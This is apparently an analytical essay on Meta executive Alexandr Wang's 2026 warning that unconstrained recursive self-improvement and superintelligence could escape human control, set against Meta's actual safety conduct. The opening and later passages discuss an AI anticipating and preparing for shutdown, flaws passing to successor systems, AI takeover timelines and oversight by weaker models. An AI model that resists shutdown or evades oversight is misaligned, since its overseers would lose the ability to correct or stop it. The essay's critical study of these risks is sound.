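To control an AI system, people have to notice when it is going wrong and be able to stop it in time. Recursive self-improvement makes flaws harder to catch, because one system could pass a flaw to its successor before anyone had finished examining the first. A system that plans better than its overseers would also be harder to stop, since it might anticipate a shutdown and prepare for it. These problems don't prove that control is impossible, but anyone who says it will be manageable has the burden of showing why.

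The Riemann proof suggests a possible reply. People trust 60,000 pages that hardly anyone can follow because a computer has checked them, so they can sometimes verify an alien mind's work without understanding it. Developers might hope to supervise superintelligence in a similar way, using trusted programs or weaker models to check what the stronger ones do. But Lean needs an exact statement of what the proof must establish. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, whereas nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for an AI system to remain under human control. In this respect, Wang's example supports his conclusion more than he seems to have noticed.

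"1000x smarter" adds little beyond emphasis, because there is no scale on which intelligence can be multiplied. IQ ranks people against one another, so an IQ a thousand times the average has no meaning. This would matter little if Wang were only expressing alarm, but anyone who wanted to act on the warning would need to know where control becomes doubtful, and the phrase doesn't indicate whether that happens at ten times smarter or only twice.

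More seriously, his two worries call for different remedies. Recursive self-improvement worries him when it is "fully unconstrained", so he might accept a slower, supervised version. He does not qualify his worry about superintelligence that outclasses people in every field. If people could not control such a system, developing it carefully would hardly matter, and the safe course would be not to build it.

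Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches that conclusion about AI companies in general. He writes that most of their leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better solution, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large laboratory who also did not want humanity to lose power permanently, but who thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other outcome once it came.

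Wang rejects this resignation, but he has already conceded much of the case for it by saying that control over a vastly superior system is hard to imagine. To be consistent, he has to deny that such a system is coming regardless, and he seems to do so when he attacks the idea that superintelligence is "inevitable". That is a striking position for the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. He may have in mind a more modest superintelligence that people could control, but in the passages the press quoted he doesn't describe one or say where development should stop.

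### Does he support a ban?

Wang says that *unconstrained* recursive self-improvement would probably escape human control, which a reader could easily mistake for a demand to prohibit all of it. Wikipedia's article on him says that he supports an immediate ban, citing Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026). That headline describes a warning, and none of the passages quoted by Nash, Lichtenberg or Kanchwala contains a call for a ban.

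His reply to a critic the same weekend makes it even less likely that he wants a ban. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he cited with approval Mark Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory to devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Someone who wanted an immediate ban would have asked laboratories to devote all their compute to serving people and customers. The demand in the same article to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence came from Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat responding to Wang. On this evidence, Wikipedia's claim is wrong.

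Wang wants the industry to be thoughtful about the future and to take "meaningfully different actions", but he doesn't say which actions. What his statement requires therefore depends on what counts as a constraint. Any laboratory with a budget and a way to shut its systems down is constrained in some sense, so a rival executive could agree with the statement without changing anything.

Zuckerberg's limit on computing power is the closest thing to a concrete answer, but it is weak. It restricts only the share of computing power used for self-improvement, so a company that cut that share from 50% to 10% while expanding to five times as many computers would be doing as much of it as before. "Vast majority" is also undefined, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a training run was meant to serve customers or to build the next AI researcher. If AI research comes to need little enough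 computing power, the permitted minority of computers might also be enough.

Stronger constraints are easy to think of. A company could require people to examine and approve each new system before that system works on its successor. This would directly address Wang's worry about pace if the examination were more than a formality. Outside evaluators could have the power to refuse approval. Congress could require a way to shut systems down, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, goes further. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano's condition for resuming is still imprecise, but he does say what should stop. Wang has come close to Christiano's view of the problem but hasn't named a remedy.

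In the quoted passages, Wang doesn't mention government or testing, though he had urged testing on Congress for years. He describes biology, weapons and hacking as fields where AI is powerful or will speed up research, but doesn't warn about terrorists or criminals. He doesn't mention China either, although "the whole industry" presumably includes DeepSeek. If it does, leaving the default path would take some understanding between Washington and Beijing. If he meant only American companies, he was asking them to accept a restraint that his letter to Trump would have led them to regard as losing.

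### How far his view has moved

Wang has changed his mind about forecasts of AGI. In 2023 he treated them as largely a distraction, but three years later he was forecasting something more powerful and asking people to prepare for it.

Wang's view on loss of control has changed less than the headlines made it seem. In March 2025 he had already put his name to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which described the danger of automated AI research. In November 2024 he had advised worrying more about misuse, but only as long as AI could not meaningfully improve itself. By November 2026 he thought it was about to be able to. He may have held the same principle throughout and given loss of control a higher priority only because the models improved.

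His standard of evidence has shifted more. In the 2024 interview he dismissed general arguments about the danger of powerful AI and asked for measurements of specific capabilities. Two years later he made a general argument himself, based on one extraordinary proof and his own inability to picture people in charge. He did not say which measurement would be a reason for a laboratory to stop.

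## How have safety advocates judged him, and does Meta's conduct match his words?

Wang's essay drew more than 8 million views in its first half day, according to a count by The Next Web that Lichtenberg repeats. AI safety researchers and the leading laboratories were already arguing about handover, and much of the reaction to the essay became part of that argument.

### A safety warning or a jab at a rival?

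Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Executives at other companies were objecting to this view increasingly openly, though without naming Anthropic. Mills quotes Wang's line about handover as an example, along with a similar one from Sam Altman. On this reading, Wang was also contrasting Meta favorably with a competitor that was ahead of it.

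The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but he expects them to keep many others, including some that AI would make better. A company spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows AI risk, calls the accusation against Anthropic uncharitable, because anyone who gives an AI agent a programming job has already let it make some decisions. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can later stop doing so. The danger lies in decisions that people can't reverse, and Wang and Amodei may not disagree much about those.

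### Is rejecting a handover a plan?

Mowshowitz has a more serious objection that applies to AI companies in general. In *AI #197*, he writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even if developers got lucky and built a superintelligence that shared human values, strong forces would push people to let it decide. He argues that a company with no answer for this case should not be trying to build such a system. He had made the same point more tentatively a week earlier in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

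An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described one of those forces in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations that bet on AI have done better than those that did not. Whatever their original goals, he said, these organisations end up speeding AI along and giving more of themselves over to it. If he is right, a handover could happen without anyone choosing it, simply because each company tries not to fall behind.

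The objection applies to Wang, who did not explain how a company would resist the pressure that roon describes. An author can reasonably raise an alarm before having a solution, but people can expect more from Wang than from a commentator because he runs one of the laboratories.

Others have been more specific. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants developers to use AI to monitor other AI, and to keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead that badly behaved ones never become dangerous. He thinks people will quickly lose control of AI on the current path. His approach would need a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. Meta could publish these figures without waiting for a law to require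 it, and they would show whether it was approaching the process that worries Wang.

Safety writers had also taken Wang's earlier work seriously. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz agreed with the premise of Wang's paper that governments need a realistic plan for superintelligence.

### Lawmakers and public figures

Members of Congress responded to the essay within hours. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for a ban in response, is an original co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026), the bill would freeze the training, fine-tuning and release of any model built with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and had written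 safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 took nearly four times that many operations, so the bill Wang's words helped promote could stop much of his division's work. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Neither chamber's version has left committee, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress sits in January 2027.

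Senator Cory Booker made a narrower demand, that Congress "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement". This is closer to what Wang wrote.

Outside Congress, both liberal and conservative commentators were alarmed. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, responded with "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything possible to stop the laboratories from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Giella also quotes the journalist Jemele Hill, who compared the moment to a disaster film in which a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone keeps making grocery lists.

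Kelly stressed that the warning came from the head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, which matters because Wang's employer would profit more from reassurance. His position makes the warning more credible, but it doesn't show that he is acting on it. Favreau took the warning as a reason to restrain the laboratories, including Wang's. Jacob Coxon at least gave up his job at Anthropic when he warned earlier in 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Wang kept his at Meta. Wang may believe he can do more good from inside, but that would be easier to believe if Meta's choices showed it.

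### Did Meta delay Muse for safety?

Wang answered the backlash by writing, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." In his reply to Favreau he said he was proud of his and Mark Zuckerberg's safety work, and that Meta was "investing more in safety every day". He pointed to Meta's decision to delay Muse for months and to Zuckerberg's request that every laboratory use most of its computing power to serve customers.

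A laboratory that slows down alone mostly just falls behind its competitors. The path would be easier to avoid if several companies slowed down together, which is the most obvious way of changing course. Wang wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever", but Faisal reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's leader, had already rejected calls from Amodei and Altman for a coordinated slowdown.

Faisal says that Wang attributed the Muse delay to safety concerns. Lichtenberg mentions the delay without giving a reason. Seven weeks earlier, when he was not responding to critics, Wang had explained the product's long development in much more detail in a 5 October interview with the podcaster David Senra. The interview appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026).

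Wang told Senra that in February 2026 he and his colleague Nat Friedman spent most of their spare time with OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI agent act on its user's behalf. Wang gave his agent access to his email and photos and had it question him about his psychology. He compared the result to three years of therapy in a single conversation. He said his team built a prototype of Muse, Meta's own personal agent, in a week or two and showed it to the board.

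The prototype sometimes delighted people but mostly worked badly. Wang had seen users gradually abandon OpenClaw for the same reason, so the team listed more than a hundred things a good personal agent should do, wrote a test for each and set a minimum score for launch. Many versions of the model passed about eighty and failed about twenty. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to pass them all. Meta launched the agent in September, seven months after the prototype.

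When Wang explained the seven months to Senra, he described a product that wasn't ready. In a delay for safety, Meta would have had a version that worked well enough to sell and held it back because it failed a safety test. Wang did not describe such a version.

Reliability is only part of safety. An agent that can read someone's email and act for them can do harm by misunderstanding an instruction, and Wang said Muse needed to check with its user when it was unsure. Friedman called one of his memos to the board "Trust Is a Must". But an agent could pass all these tests and still help a criminal write malicious code. It could also follow instructions perfectly while its successors became impossible to control.

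Wang might have meant a different delay. Meta released the Muse Spark model in April 2026 but repeatedly postponed the interface that would let outside developers build on it. The Miami Herald, citing Reuters, attributes this to software bugs and infrastructure problems that Meta found in testing. Meta also did not hold back its models while it worked on the agent. Fortune (2026) reported the release of Muse Spark 1.1 in July, two months before the agent's launch. Meta may have had safety concerns as well, but the detailed accounts point to engineering problems as the main reason for both delays.

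### Where the computing power goes

Zuckerberg's call to put customers first is hard to check from Meta's accounts. The company expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure. It has raised the bottom of that range in every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. It spent $34.91 billion in the third quarter. This money pays for data centres, and the same chips can run a shopping assistant or an automated researcher, so the totals don't show whether Meta's priorities match what Wang said about them.

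Any limit on the share of computing power is a weaker restraint because Meta has become more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said at the April launch it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Meta also had commercial reasons to prefer what Zuckerberg recommended. Wang told Senra that in early 2026 the whole industry felt pressure to compete with Anthropic on coding agents, the kind of product most directly useful for automating AI research. Meta concentrated on personal agents because its apps reach about 3.5 billion people a day and consumer products suited it best. If every lab followed Zuckerberg's advice, Anthropic would have to change its plans much more than Meta would. The advice could still be good, and a company is more likely to keep a promise that also makes it money, but Zuckerberg's recommendation is poor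 evidence that Meta has given anything up for safety.

### Tests, ratings and the Paris Call

Meta said at the April launch that Muse Spark had gone through extensive safety evaluation. It also described the model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company has to validate each generation before training a larger one. This could be a real constraint of the kind Wang left undefined in his essay, provided that a bad safety result can stop Meta from training the next model. Meta presented the ladder mainly as a way to make performance gains predictable.

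Outsiders can fairly ask how far to trust Meta's own testing. In April 2025, critics accused the company of training an earlier model on the questions used to test it, which a Meta executive called "simply not true". Wang joined Meta two months later and was not involved.

He also inherited Meta's approach to severe risks. In the first version of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk, and to withhold a model that would significantly help an attacker. These commitments are firmer than anything in Wang's essay. But the framework covered catastrophic misuse through cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and left out loss of control.

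The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Meta a D in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received the top grade, a C+. Wang had run Meta's laboratory for less than six months by then and had not released a Muse model, so the grade mostly reflects other people's decisions, though it does show how much he had to improve.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that neither Meta nor Google was among them. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing would have required little of Meta, so its absence is weak evidence of how carefully it works. But its absence fits poorly with Wang's appeal, less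 than two weeks later, for the whole industry to leave its default path.

### Zuckerberg's essay

On 10 August 2026, three months before Wang's warning, Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* set out a much more cheerful view. He finds it "surprising" that so many people building AI talk of doom. Platformer contrasts the essay with years of warnings from Altman and Amodei, and reads it as Zuckerberg's attempt to set himself and Meta apart from them.

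Zuckerberg and Wang agree that individuals should be in charge. Zuckerberg rejects the idea that superintelligence, or a few experts who control it, should decide what is best for humanity. He wants to give everyone a personal agent and let people pursue their own aims, which is close to Wang's hope that AI will give everyone more agency. Wang told Senra that he had helped write Zuckerberg's 2025 memo on personal superintelligence, which helps explain the similarity.

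Wang and Zuckerberg differ over whether people will be able to stay in charge. Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety, because no government or company can easily dominate the rest if everyone has a capable assistant that does what its owner wants. This is a serious answer to the danger of concentrated power, but it depends on the assistants continuing to obey, which Wang finds hard to imagine once they are vastly more capable than people.

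Catastrophic misuse is a problem for Zuckerberg's view even if every assistant obeys. Balance works when defence can keep up with attack, but one person with an engineered virus could infect millions before their assistants had designed a vaccine, let alone found a factory to make it. Meta can reduce this risk by running the agents on its own computers and refusing dangerous requests, which is safer than publishing a model's weights. But Meta would then keep some central power, because it would decide what billions of people may ask for.

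Zuckerberg also writes as though superintelligence is on its way, with people using it "in the next few years". Wang later said that assuming it is inevitable is lazy thinking. Zuckerberg says he can't understand why anyone who expects AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". By November, someone could have asked Wang, the head of Zuckerberg's own laboratory, nearly the same question.

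His agents would work around the clock on their owners' health, finances and relationships. Owners could switch them off, so this is far from surrendering society's future, but a handover by default might begin this way, with each person delegating a little more because the agent does it better. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, a consultant who uses AI every day, more harshly calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

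### Who decided what?

Zuckerberg is responsible for his essay and for the call to put customers first. He also makes the final decisions on Meta's spending. In a magazine profile that Senra quoted to Wang, Zuckerberg said he could not lose control of the company and did not need to raise money, so he could keep going for a very long time. Early in 2026 Meta cut thousands of jobs and told investors it needed the savings for AI. Wang influences plans on this scale, but it would be unfair to treat them as his.

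Nothing public shows who kept Meta out of the Paris Call or how far Wang shaped the safety rules for Muse. He probably shared the decision to launch the agent, since he described it to Senra as the work of a small team with Zuckerberg's backing.

Wang is responsible for the November essay and for the defence that followed, including his use of the Muse delay. He also has real power over how Meta builds its models, with more than 200 researchers reporting directly to him. His division defined "a good personal agent" through a hundred tests and set a minimum score on each that Muse had to reach before release. When he defended Meta's safety record, he did not name a similar test for loss of control.
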